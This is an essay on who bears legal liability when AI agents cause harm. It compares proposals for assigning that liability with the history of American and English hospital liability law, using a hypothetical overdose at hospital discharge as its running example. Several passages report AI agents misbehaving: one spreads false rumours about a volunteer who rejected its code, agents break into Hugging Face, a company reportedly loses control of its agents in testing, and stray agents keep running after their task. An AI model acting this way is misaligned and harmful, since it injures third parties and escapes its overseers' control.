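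Yao would have courts sort cases by checking the agent's log to see whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of subtasks connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the discharge case, the answer to all four is yes. The overdose was a bad means of pursuing the doctor's own goal, so the contractor analogy applies. If no chain had connected the goal to the harm, Yao would compare the agent to an employee on a "frolic", the old term for abandoning the job for private purposes. Employers are not liable for frolics, and in Yao's scheme the developer would be strictly liable instead.

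Yao's argument is weak in how it assigns responsibility after releasing the user. Somebody injured by a careless contractor, or by an employee on a frolic, can sue that contractor or employee. Yao uses these rules to release the user, but finds no contractor or employee to sue, and so puts the developer or deployer in that place. That may be sensible policy, but it rests on a separate judgment that these firms should have restricted what the agent could do, rather than on the control test.

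The contractor analogy could also reward users for not supervising their agents, because a user who specifies only a goal is less likely to be held liable than one who supervises each step. Yao's partial answer is that users who knowingly hand over blanket authority may share the fault. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual rulings.

### Owners, collars and companies

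If a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner, and no court has to find the dog negligent. The main attraction of the Harvard comparison between agents and dogs is that no court would have to find an agent negligent either. Weinstock, interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), says that an agent's maker remains responsible even if the agent creates another agent. Weinstock would also make owners easier to find. A bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar naming its owner, and a shop could let some agents browse but not buy.

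This comparison is hard to apply to the discharge because too many parties look like owners. The hospital ran the orchestrator, the developer trained the model behind it, and the vendor owned the subagent that wrote the wrong dose. The comparison supports holding someone responsible, but it doesn't identify which of them. Weinstock worries more about agents that nobody can trace to an owner, and also mentions strays, which somebody started for a task and then left running.

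However, some of the agents the group calls wild animals have owners. Weinstock's example of a fox, a fairly harmless agent that nobody controls, spread false rumours about a software volunteer who had rejected its code. In Yao's account of what appears to be the same incident, the agent's operator had given it broad freedom to fix bugs and write blog posts, and later came forward. Farrar's example of a wolf is the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Everyone knew whose agents those were, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI over them in November. In both cases, deciding what the owner should have done differently was harder than identifying the owner.

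Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that finding an AI's owner will often be difficult and will not be enough. They imagine a household assistant that offers to speed up the internet connection. It brings in a swarm of agents from several companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection. They argue that the law needs to tie each act to a human ("thin" identity). It also needs to distinguish one AI from another ("thick" identity), so that a penalty falls on the AI whose behaviour it is meant to change.

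Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and issue narrower permissions to other agents. The manager will need money and computing power whatever its goals are, so Arbel and colleagues expect it to audit its subagents and avoid having to pay damages. They expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear.

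This deals with the doctrinal obstacle, because a company can owe a duty of care and breach it. It also conflicts with Reid and colleagues' view that legal liability cannot deter an agent. Arbel and colleagues think a penalty can work even if the agent feels nothing, provided it sets back the agent's goals. But their argument depends on agents having fairly stable goals, and on a selection process that works over the long run, while people are being injured in the meantime.

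The patient could easily end up worse off. If the orchestrator were an A-corp, the hospital would have hired an independent contractor and could disclaim liability for the A-corp's negligence. The A-corp's human owners might be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If the A-corp had $50,000, the patient would collect only that much of the $1,000,000, unless lawmakers also required such companies to hold capital or insurance.

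Shruti Rajagopalan's broader objection, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), is that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp's human owners might serve the same purpose, but it could operate without any human knowing why it acted as it did.

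### The human told to watch

Yao, like Tomašev and colleagues, wants a person to approve an agent's riskier steps, including any that are irreversible or affect a third party. Under this rule, someone would have had to approve the 5 milligrams. That person would also be a convenient defendant because a person, unlike the software, can be negligent.

The best-known example of such a person is Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in an Uber test vehicle that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its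 own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Vasquez was distracted by a phone. The board listed her inattention first among the causes, followed by Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces.

Within weeks of the crash, Uber reached a settlement that compensated members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. The following year they charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

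Tomašev and colleagues take the phrase "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Vasquez is an imperfect example because watching the road was the whole job and an attentive driver might have braked in time. The argument is stronger when even a supervisor who tried could not have done the job. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart. They would assign a duty only if the person can practically carry it out with the support available, and they consider it unrealistic to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

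Lawton, Morgan and colleagues applied the argument to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). In the usual design, the software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician therefore makes the final decision and is an easier target for a negligence claim than the software company, even if the company's product caused the mistake. The argument defends the clinician only if wrong advice is hard to resist, and there is good experimental evidence that it is.

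Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 American hospital clinicians. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model, for instance one biased toward diagnosing heart failure in heavier patients, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. With these images, the biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased predictions alone.

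That is a problem for Yao's proposal to make a professional's liability depend partly on whether the software displayed its sources and uncertainty. Yao recognizes that such displays might overload people instead of helping them. Highlighted X-rays are a crude kind of explanation, and a medicine list with the chart's figure printed beside it would probably work better. But a court should not assume that a clinician could have caught the error just because an explanation was on the screen.

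Jurors may be less forgiving when a person overrules an AI that turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 adults act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 73% when the radiologist had overruled an AI that spotted the bleed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI. Telling participants that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms reduced the 73% to about 49%.

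These people read a summary alone and never deliberated, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The pattern is still worrying alongside Jabbour's result. A doctor who overrules the software takes a legal risk if the software is right, and one who follows it puts the patient at risk if it is wrong. The experiment also suggests that telling jurors how often the system is wrong would be a simple improvement, since those who knew this judged the doctor less harshly.

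### People who know only their own step

A supervisor knows there is a system to supervise, but the taskers Krook considers may know nothing about the plan they are helping to carry out. An agent with a payment card can already hire people through ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. RentAHuman was built for this purpose, and its listings have included tasting food and attending meetings. One agent advertised for somebody to hand its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30.

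In discussing crime, Krook compares an orchestrating agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. In the first of three scenarios, a user has a lawful aim, but the agent breaks the law to achieve it. In the second, nobody can identify the user or establish what they wanted. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people to carry it out. Under the innocent agent principle, criminal law generally excuses a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime and punishes whoever used them. But if an AI used them and its user intended nothing unlawful, there may be nobody with the guilty mind that most serious crimes require.

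Krook suggests holding users and taskers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, and creating separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Krook would also hold developers strictly liable for harm to the public, but rejects punishing the agents as impractical.

Much of this problem disappears in a civil claim. The patient doesn't need to prove that the visiting nurse knew about the overdose, only that a reasonable nurse would have questioned it. An innocent tasker can therefore still be negligent, and so can a user who meant no harm. But splitting up the work still matters, because it limits what each person can notice. A courier who delivers a sealed box of the drug can't notice the wrong dose, and a nurse without the chart can judge the dose only by the figure itself. An orchestrator that gives each person the minimum information, which is good practice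 for privacy, also withholds what would have made it careless for them to carry on. Krook's strict liability for taskers would fit poorly here, because many taskers could not pay and most could not have prevented the harm.

The patient's claim is easier in one respect, though, when the orchestrator directs a human, because a nurse, unlike a subagent, can commit a wrong for which someone else is vicariously liable. If the hospital's software specifies the drug, the dose, the time and the method, the patient can argue that the hospital controlled how the nurse worked, even if an agency pays the nurse's wages. This argument applies the borrowed-servant rule, but treats the orchestrator as the means of control rather than as the servant. It weakens as the instructions become more general, and it fails if the nurse behaved reasonably. It would be strongest against firms that use AI agents to direct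 casual workers in detail while treating those workers as independent.

### The excuse that California has ruled out

Firms might try to exploit the gap by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada tried this after a passenger relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to prohibit this argument, describes the case and reports no example of a defendant succeeding with the argument.

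The bill became section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The section defines AI as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), a definition broad enough to include both the orchestrator and the subagent.

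The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about what the AI did. TechNet also thought the bill came close to imposing strict liability. The legislature responded by adding a subsection that allows every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of "any other person or entity".

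The hospital cannot defend itself by arguing that the orchestrator acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a tenfold error from a subagent that had passed every test. A judge will sometimes have difficulty telling these two defenses apart. The hospital can also blame the vendor or the nurse, though presumably it cannot assign a share of the fault to the software. It is also unclear whether the nurse, who did not choose to take instructions from an AI, has "used" it.

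The statute does not reduce the patient's burden of proof. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian injured because navigation software misread a road closure and accelerated. The pedestrian would win by showing that the company had skimped on design or testing, whatever the AI had "decided". The new section would not help a pedestrian who could not show this.

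No court appears to have applied the section so far. The legislature's analysis called the bill "largely preemptive" because AI companies had been relying on other defences, such as free speech. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in comes closest to the issue. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the complaint rejects talk of a "rogue" agent as a story that lets the company disclaim preventable harm. But the state's claims rest on public nuisance and consumer protection law, so a court could decide them without applying AB 316. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Lansing, the complaint also alleges that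 OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the company would find it hard to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable, which is the argument that AB 316 leaves open.

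## How hospitals became answerable for care

Hospitals once often avoided liability with an excuse similar to the one California now denies to companies using AI. When a doctor or nurse injured a patient, the hospital could argue that its staff had acted on their own responsibility, and for decades many American judges agreed. Many also held that patients could not sue charities, and most hospitals were charities. From the 1940s, courts increasingly withdrew both protections and made hospitals liable for their employees, as other employers already were. Some courts then gave hospitals duties of their own, so that a hospital could be liable for its part in an injury even if it did not employ the careless doctor.

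### An immunity based on an overruled case

The highest court in Massachusetts brought charitable immunity to American hospitals in 1876, when it stopped a charity patient from suing over a student doctor's careless operation. The judges regarded the hospital's donations as a trust fund that could not be used to pay injury claims. They relied on an English decision that the House of Lords had overruled ten years earlier, as Bobbe explains in *Tort Liability of Hospitals in New York* (1952).

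Other American courts copied the result and looked for better reasons. Some said that anyone who accepts charity gives up the right to sue the giver, much as a wounded stranger would not sue the Good Samaritan. Bobbe objected that a delirious or unconscious patient cannot give up anything. Courts applied the theory even to people who had paid. A Michigan father who paid a dollar a day for his baby's care recovered nothing when the hospital gave the baby to the wrong person. Rhode Island's judges instead held a hospital liable in 1879 and said that the legislature could create an exemption, which it later did.

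### The woman who refused an operation

Mary Schloendorff went into the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. The hospital treated poor patients free and charged the rest $7 a week for board, which did not cover its costs, and its doctors worked without pay. One of them found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether to identify the lump but told the doctors not to operate. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses disputed her story, but the appeal judges had to assume it was true because the trial judge had not let the jury decide.

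Writing for the New York Court of Appeals in *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo explained that courts had excused hospitals on two grounds. The first was that a patient who accepts charity waives the right to sue, which did not fit a woman who had refused the operation. Cardozo therefore relied on the second, that doctors are independent contractors. On this view a hospital finds doctors for patients rather than treating them itself, and it has done its duty if it chooses the doctors carefully. Cardozo compared the hospital, as the Rhode Island case had, to a man who kindly pays a doctor to visit a sick neighbour and is not responsible for the doctor's mistakes.

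The illustration suits an unpaid visiting surgeon fairly well but suits nurses badly, because the hospital employed them. Cardozo still treated a nurse who prepares a patient for surgery as the surgeon's delegate, much as other courts did when they held the surgeon liable for a nurse's mistakes. He accepted that the superintendent, the orderlies and other administrative staff were the hospital's servants, and that nurses might have some duties that concerned running the hospital rather than following the doctor's orders.

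Schloendorff had told the night nurse that she was not to have an operation. Cardozo did not think this put the hospital on notice, because nurses were "drilled to habits of strict obedience" and would trust an eminent surgeon. But he thought the hospital might be liable along with the surgeons if a patient struggled or cried out, and the administrators realised what was happening but still let the surgeons use the ward.

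### Hot water bottles and bed rails

For the next four decades, New York's courts sorted hospital work into "administrative" acts, for which the hospital was liable, and "medical" acts, for which it was not. They abandoned the distinction in a case about a fire that severely burned Isabel Bing during surgery at St John's Episcopal Hospital. Her own doctor was operating on her. Before he came in, the hospital's anaesthetist and a nurse had painted her skin with a flammable antiseptic, and some of it had dripped onto the sheets beneath her. The nurses knew the danger and had instructions to inspect the linen and remove anything stained, but they did not look. When the surgeon applied a heated instrument, he smelled singed cloth, threw water on the area and continued operating.

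A jury found both the surgeon and the hospital liable. Three appeal judges, a bare majority, then cleared the hospital because putting on antiseptic was part of the operation and so a medical act. When the case reached the state's highest court, Judge Stanley Fuld used *Bing v. Thunig* (1957) to abolish the distinction. He listed earlier New York decisions in pairs:

| Administrative, so the hospital was liable | Medical, so it was not |
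|---|---|
| Placing a badly capped hot water bottle on a patient | Leaving a hot water bottle on a patient too long |
| Giving blood to the wrong patient | Giving the wrong blood to the right patient |
| Injecting with a badly sterilised needle | Giving an injection badly |
| Not fitting bed rails after a nurse had decided they were necessary | Not deciding that necessary bed rails were needed |

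Fuld could find no principle in the list. The labels did not depend on how careless the nurse had been, how badly she had hurt the patient or whether the hospital could have prevented it. Borrowing a phrase from Bobbe, he called the distinction a compromise between ordinary employers' liability and total immunity. That is probably why courts never settled where the line fell. Judges were using the description of an act to decide how much immunity to keep, and a lawyer could describe most acts either way. The overdose in the hypothetical discharge would have been just as hard to classify, since copying a number from a chart is clerical and specifying a dose is medical.

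Fuld also rejected the idea that doctors and nurses were too skilled to count as employees. Airlines were liable for their pilots and railways for their engineers, and New York already held its city hospitals liable for their doctors. The law treated a nurse as an independent contractor if she injured a patient, but as an employee entitled to compensation if the same act injured her. Bobbe had made a similar point, citing an early employers' liability case, decided in 1691, about a ship's master, whose work took skill and independent judgment.

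The fear that one large award could ruin a hospital had been more reasonable in the nineteenth century. By 1957 hospitals could buy insurance, and Fuld had heard of no disaster in the states that let patients sue. He replaced the old rule with the one for any other employer, under which a hospital was liable if the careless person was its employee and was acting within the scope of the job. The hospital faced a new trial under that rule.

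Pennsylvania abolished charitable immunity in 1965, which opened charitable hospitals to liability for their employees. But that liability did not help patients injured by independent doctors, and many doctors in American hospitals were independent.

### A broken leg in Illinois

On 5 November 1960, Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game. At the local hospital in Charleston, Illinois, Dr Alexander, who was on emergency call, put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain. His toes swelled and darkened, and eventually became cold and numb. The doctor notched the cast around the toes the next evening and cut it back about three inches the following day. On the third day he split the cast with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. Nurses saw blood and other fluid seeping out, and one witness said they had not smelled anything so bad since the Second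 World War.

Darling stayed there until 19 November, when he was moved to a hospital in St Louis. A specialist found a lot of dead tissue, which he blamed on the leg swelling against the cast and losing circulation. He operated several times but had to amputate below the knee. Dr Alexander settled for $40,000. The jury set the loss at $150,000, so the hospital owed the remaining $110,000.

The hospital argued that only a licensed person may practise medicine, so a corporation was "powerless under the law to forbid or command any act by a physician". It also said that it had chosen its doctors carefully and had looked after Darling as well as similar hospitals in the area would have. Schaefer (1965), in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, upheld the verdict. He thought it could rest either on the hospital's shortage of nurses able to recognise and report gangrene, or on its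 failure to review the doctor's treatment and require him to consult a specialist.

The first failure was less novel than the second. The nurses worked for the hospital, so after *Bing* a court could have held it liable for their mistakes under ordinary employers' liability. The second failure concerned what the hospital should have done about a doctor whose decisions it did not make. That duty also depended on nurses behaving quite unlike those Cardozo had described. Schaefer expected a nurse who saw the signs to tell the doctor and, if he did nothing, to tell the hospital authorities.

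To show what a careful hospital would have done, Darling's lawyers relied on Illinois's licensing regulations, national hospital accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws. *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital and Its Legacy* (Wiet, 2005) reports that the bylaws called for a consultation in major cases where the patient was not a good risk. Schaefer treated these documents like evidence of custom. They helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but breaking one did not automatically make the hospital negligent. The hospital also could not win just by proving that neighbouring hospitals were no better. Schaefer quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had said in a 1932 case about tugs without radios that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices.

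Schaefer also used the case to end what was left of charitable immunity in Illinois. Patients there could already collect from a charity's insurance but not from its trust funds. The hospital therefore wanted the judgment cut to $100,000, the limit of its policy. Schaefer objected that such a rule would let a charity limit its liability by choosing how much insurance to buy. Because other charities might have relied on the old rule, the change applied only to Darling and later cases.

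Wiet calls the decision, which involved a rural hospital with fifty beds, the "Big Bang" of hospital liability and considers its ruling on evidence the most radical part. Accreditation standards, state regulations and bylaws contain an almost endless number of possible duties, and a patient needs to succeed on only one. Darling's lawyers put about thirty to the jury. Wiet, who was a hospital group's general counsel for almost twenty years, writes with some feeling about this, but also believes the decision gave accreditation standards "teeth", because hospitals now risked large payments if they ignored them.

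### Four duties in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania first recognised corporate negligence, a hospital's liability for breaching its own duties to patients, in 1991. The case concerned Linda Thompson, who was in a collision with a school bus in March 1978. Her husband told the emergency staff at Nason Hospital that she had a pacemaker and took Coumadin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A nurse asked Dr Schultz, a general practitioner who had treated Thompson before and happened to be in the building, to look after her. Schultz did not work for the hospital but had staff privileges, or permission to treat patients there.

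The next morning Thompson could not move her left foot. By the third day doctors had noted signs of bleeding that they linked to her drugs, and on the fourth her left side was completely paralysed. Schultz then transferred her to a larger hospital, where tests found a large pool of blood in her brain. She went home without regaining the use of her left side.

The trial judge dismissed the claim against the hospital before trial, but an appeal court restored it. Zappala (1991), in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, upheld the appeal court's decision and adopted four duties that courts in other states had already recognised. A hospital must:

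- take reasonable care to keep its buildings and equipment safe and adequate;
- select and keep only competent doctors;
- oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls;
- adopt and enforce rules and policies that ensure good care.

The patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known of the danger, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. In Thompson's case, the hospital's rules required its medical staff to make sure doctors called for consultations when needed. She claimed that the people treating her could see she was getting worse. Zappala thought that was enough for a jury to consider.

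Justice Flaherty dissented, joined by the chief justice. He accused the majority of picking a wealthy defendant and making hospitals guarantee the work of people they did not employ, which he said would raise the cost of care. He also saw no logical reason to limit the rule to hospitals, so any company might have to pay for its independent contractors' mistakes.

"Guarantee" overstates what the majority decided. A hospital that chose its doctors well, had sensible rules and missed nothing it should have noticed would not be liable for a doctor's lapse. But Flaherty's concern about where the principle stops was reasonable. Illinois courts have since applied *Darling* to a health maintenance organisation, a type of insurer that arranges care through doctors it contracts with. Wiet explains that the dispute was about whether the organisation had let a doctor take on too many patients.

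### A surgeon who did not meet the hospital's rules

The duty to select competent doctors produces the clearest cases, because a hospital can check a doctor's training before anyone gets hurt. Jean Frigo had diabetes and an infected ulcer at the site of a bunion on her left foot. In October 1998, a podiatrist, Dr Kirchner, operated on the bunion anyway at Silver Cross Hospital in Illinois. The infection spread to the bone, and surgeons amputated the foot the following year.

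Kirchner held "category II" privileges, which covered more advanced foot surgery. When he applied in 1992, the hospital's rules required extra surgical training, such as a surgical residency or board certification, but he had neither. The hospital tightened the rules in 1993 to require a 12-month surgical residency, a written examination and 30 operation reports, but kept renewing his privileges. Its president testified that the medical staff had considered Kirchner covered by a "grandfather clause" for established practitioners, then admitted that the rules had no such clause. The board had the final say on privileges but did not usually look at a doctor's file.

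Kirchner settled for $900,000, and a jury awarded Frigo about $7.78 million against the hospital. Neville (2007), in *Frigo v. Silver Cross Hosp*, upheld the award and listed what a patient must prove in a claim for negligent credentialing:

- the hospital failed to take reasonable care in giving the doctor privileges;
- the doctor was negligent while using them;
- giving the privileges was a proximate cause of the injury.

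The hospital's best argument was that Kirchner had performed hundreds of operations there over six years without a complaint. Neville answered partly that Kirchner could not have operated on Frigo without the privileges. That alone is not enough, because it would make a hospital liable for any mistake by a doctor whose paperwork was incomplete. Frigo's podiatry expert gave stronger evidence by tracing the mistakes to the training Kirchner lacked. For example, Kirchner was later unable to find the screw he had put in her foot, and bacteria grew around it for months. One judge agreed that the hospital was negligent but worried that a jury instruction in the case could make hospitals in other cases liable for everything such a doctor did.

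Silver Cross also complained that it could not defend itself properly because a state law kept its credentials committee's discussions secret. Neville replied that the law protected the committee's deliberations but not the bylaws, which Frigo could compare with Kirchner's record. Being able to use the bylaws as evidence makes the claim practical for patients. It could also give hospitals a reason to write vaguer bylaws, although the accreditation standards limit how vague they can be.

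### Doctors who look like staff

A hospital that lets patients think an independent doctor works for it may have to pay for the doctor's negligence, even if it chose the doctor carefully. Lawyers call this apparent authority, apparent agency or ostensible agency. It is a form of vicarious liability, so the patient must prove that the doctor was negligent but need not prove any fault in how the hospital was run.

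Wiet uses an Illinois case from 1993 as a model. A man who had chest pain while lifting weights went to an emergency room, where he signed a form saying that "physicians and employees of the hospital" would treat him. The doctor, who was in fact independent, found no heart problem and sent him home, where the man died of a heart attack that evening. The state's supreme court held that his family could sue the hospital if it had held itself out as the provider of care, the man had reasonably believed the doctor was its agent, and he had relied on that belief.

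Reliance has caused the most argument. Few people arriving in an ambulance think about who employs the doctors, and fewer would go elsewhere if they knew. Michigan's supreme court addressed this in the case of Mary Anne Markel, described in the Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Patient had reasonable belief that physician was hospital's agent* (2025). A doctor she had never met treated her under an arrangement with her family doctor that she knew nothing about. The court held that going to the hospital for treatment was enough to show reliance.

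Judges disagree about how far to take this doctrine. Dissenting in the Illinois case *York v. Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's Medical Center*, Justice Garman complained that the majority had diluted the reliance requirement so much that a patient who picked a particular doctor could still recover from the hospital. In a later majority opinion by Justice Theis, the same court refused, by four votes to three, to extend the doctrine to make a hospital liable for the employees of an independent clinic that was not a party to the case. According to HeplerBroom's *Expand the List of Hospital Apparent Agents?*, the hospital's financial support for the clinic and other links between them were not enough, because the patient had not relied on care at the hospital.

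Some of this confusion may come from a drafting error. *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart* (2024) argues that the second Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, recast cases about nondelegable duty as a loose version of apparent agency. Nondelegable duty is the rule that keeps a California surgeon responsible for sponges that nurses count. If the article is right, courts have been asking what patients believed when they should have asked what the hospital had undertaken to do.

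### The English route

English courts came closer to asking the second question. Cardozo had relied in 1914 on an English decision that surgeons were not a hospital's servants, but English judges were moving away from that decision by the 1940s. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man had a hospital operation on two stiff fingers. Staff kept his hand in a splint for about two weeks, despite his complaints of pain, and he was left with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. The Court of Appeal held the hospital authority liable. Two of the judges reasoned that the staff were its employees. Lord Justice Denning went further and said that a hospital which accepts a patient must treat that patient carefully, whether it acts through employees or contractors. He made an exception for doctors whom patients choose and employ themselves.

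The UK Supreme Court took up Denning's approach in *Woodland* (2013), a case about a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The education authority had left the lesson to a contractor, but Lord Sumption held that the authority would still be liable if the people at the pool had been careless. He limited this kind of duty to cases where the victim is especially vulnerable or dependent, the defendant has already taken the victim into its care, the victim has no control over whom the defendant uses, and the contractor is careless in the very task that the defendant had taken on. He gave patients as an example of the people such a duty protects.

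Under this approach, it does not matter what the patient believed. An American hospital may avoid liability under apparent agency by making clear to patients that its doctors are independent, although courts are reluctant to accept a form handed to someone in an emergency. The English duty depends on the hospital having taken charge of the patient, so a notice would not remove it. An English patient still has to prove that the contractor was careless.

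### What a hospital has to know

Corporate negligence has spread widely but not everywhere. Neville cites a count of 27 jurisdictions that recognised hospitals' direct liability by 1997, taken from a dissent in a Texas case. The majority in that case held that a state law barred credentialing claims unless the hospital had acted with malice. Utah's legislature abolished credentialing claims altogether in 2011. An Ohio appeal court repeated that a hospital "does not practice medicine and is incapable of committing malpractice", and the patient lost because the jury had cleared the doctors. FMG Law's *Ohio Appellate Court Ruling Reinforces Limits on Hospital Liability for Medical Malpractice* notes that Ohio hospitals can still be liable for their agents' negligence or for failing to enforce adequate policies.

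Where the claim exists, patients often struggle to prove that the hospital knew of the danger. Requiring knowledge is fair to hospitals, but if only actual knowledge counted, a hospital could protect itself by not looking, so Zappala also counted what the hospital should have known. In *Darling* and *Thompson*, the warning signs built up over several days in front of nurses and doctors, which gave the hospitals a chance to learn of the danger. A hospital doesn't have that chance when a mistake takes only a minute.

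Pennsylvania's courts still disagree about this. In 2023, the state's Superior Court ruled five to four for the hospital in *Corey v. Wilkes-Barre*. Burns White, which represented the hospital, reports that the majority required proof of "systemic" negligence and found none. Majernik (2024) reports in *Pennsylvania Superior Court Holds that Trial Court Correctly Entered Nonsuit* that the patient's expert said what "they" should have done without identifying who "they" were. Olson (2023) agreed with the result but conceded that earlier decisions about the duty to oversee staff had caused confusion. Kunselman (2023), dissenting, would have let a jury decide.

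A vaguely identified group was less of a problem for the family in *Hagans*, a vicarious liability case. They claimed that doctors at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania had waited too long to perform a caesarean in 2018. A jury awarded $182.7 million, and the court added compensation for delay, bringing the judgment to more than $207 million. The jury made no finding against any individual. The Superior Court accepted this in 2025 because the hospital had agreed that the clinicians were its agents and its lawyers had described them as a team. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to decide whether such a verdict can stand (Duane Morris, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court to Review Issues Regarding Vicarious Liability and Increased Risk*, 2026). If it can, a patient injured by a team may not have to identify the careless member, at least when the hospital accepts responsibility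 for all of them.

### Whether a hospital can direct a doctor

The oldest objection to holding hospitals responsible for care is that they cannot tell doctors how to treat patients. A federal court wrote in 1894 that a doctor who received such orders would have to disobey them if the patient's welfare required it. Hospitals made the same argument in *Darling*. In *Thompson*, the state's hospital association said it was unrealistic to expect a hospital to review each doctor's independent judgment every day.

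Neville replies that the hospital's duty is ordinarily "administrative or managerial in character". Silver Cross needed to read an application and compare it with its own rules, which it could do without knowing how to operate on a bunion. In Illinois, "administrative" describes what the hospital itself has to do. The word does not revive the New York distinction that *Bing* abolished, under which a hospital's liability for a nurse's mistake depended on whether the work was administrative. An Illinois hospital can be liable for its nurses whatever kind of work they were doing.

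The reply is convincing for credentials, staffing levels and written procedures, which managers control and can deal with in advance. It is less convincing for the duty to oversee treatment. Somebody had to look at Darling's toes and decide that the doctor was wrong, which is a medical judgment even if a nurse makes it on the hospital's behalf. The hospital can train nurses to recognise the signs and give them a senior doctor to call, so that the judgment reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

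In 2024, members of the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved the last draft of the medical malpractice volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. One section covers institutions' own duties and another covers vicarious liability. The volume does not require hospitals to intervene in doctors' decisions as they make them, partly because that could put institutional pressure on professional judgment. But a hospital that chooses to make medical decisions itself, or actively reviews them, must take reasonable care.

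## Which hospital duties fit the firm that runs an orchestrating agent

A hospital whose orchestrator writes a patient's medicine list has, in effect, chosen to make a medical decision itself. The old objection that hospitals cannot tell doctors how to treat patients is much weaker here, because the hospital sets the orchestrator's permissions and can switch it off. Courts have not yet settled what a deployer owes to the people its agents injure. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

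The four duties in Thompson v. Nason Hospital are a reasonable place to start. They bind only hospitals, but a court applying ordinary negligence law to a firm that deployed an agent would probably consider similar questions: what the agent could access, why the firm chose it, who monitored it, and whether anything enforced the firm's rules.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

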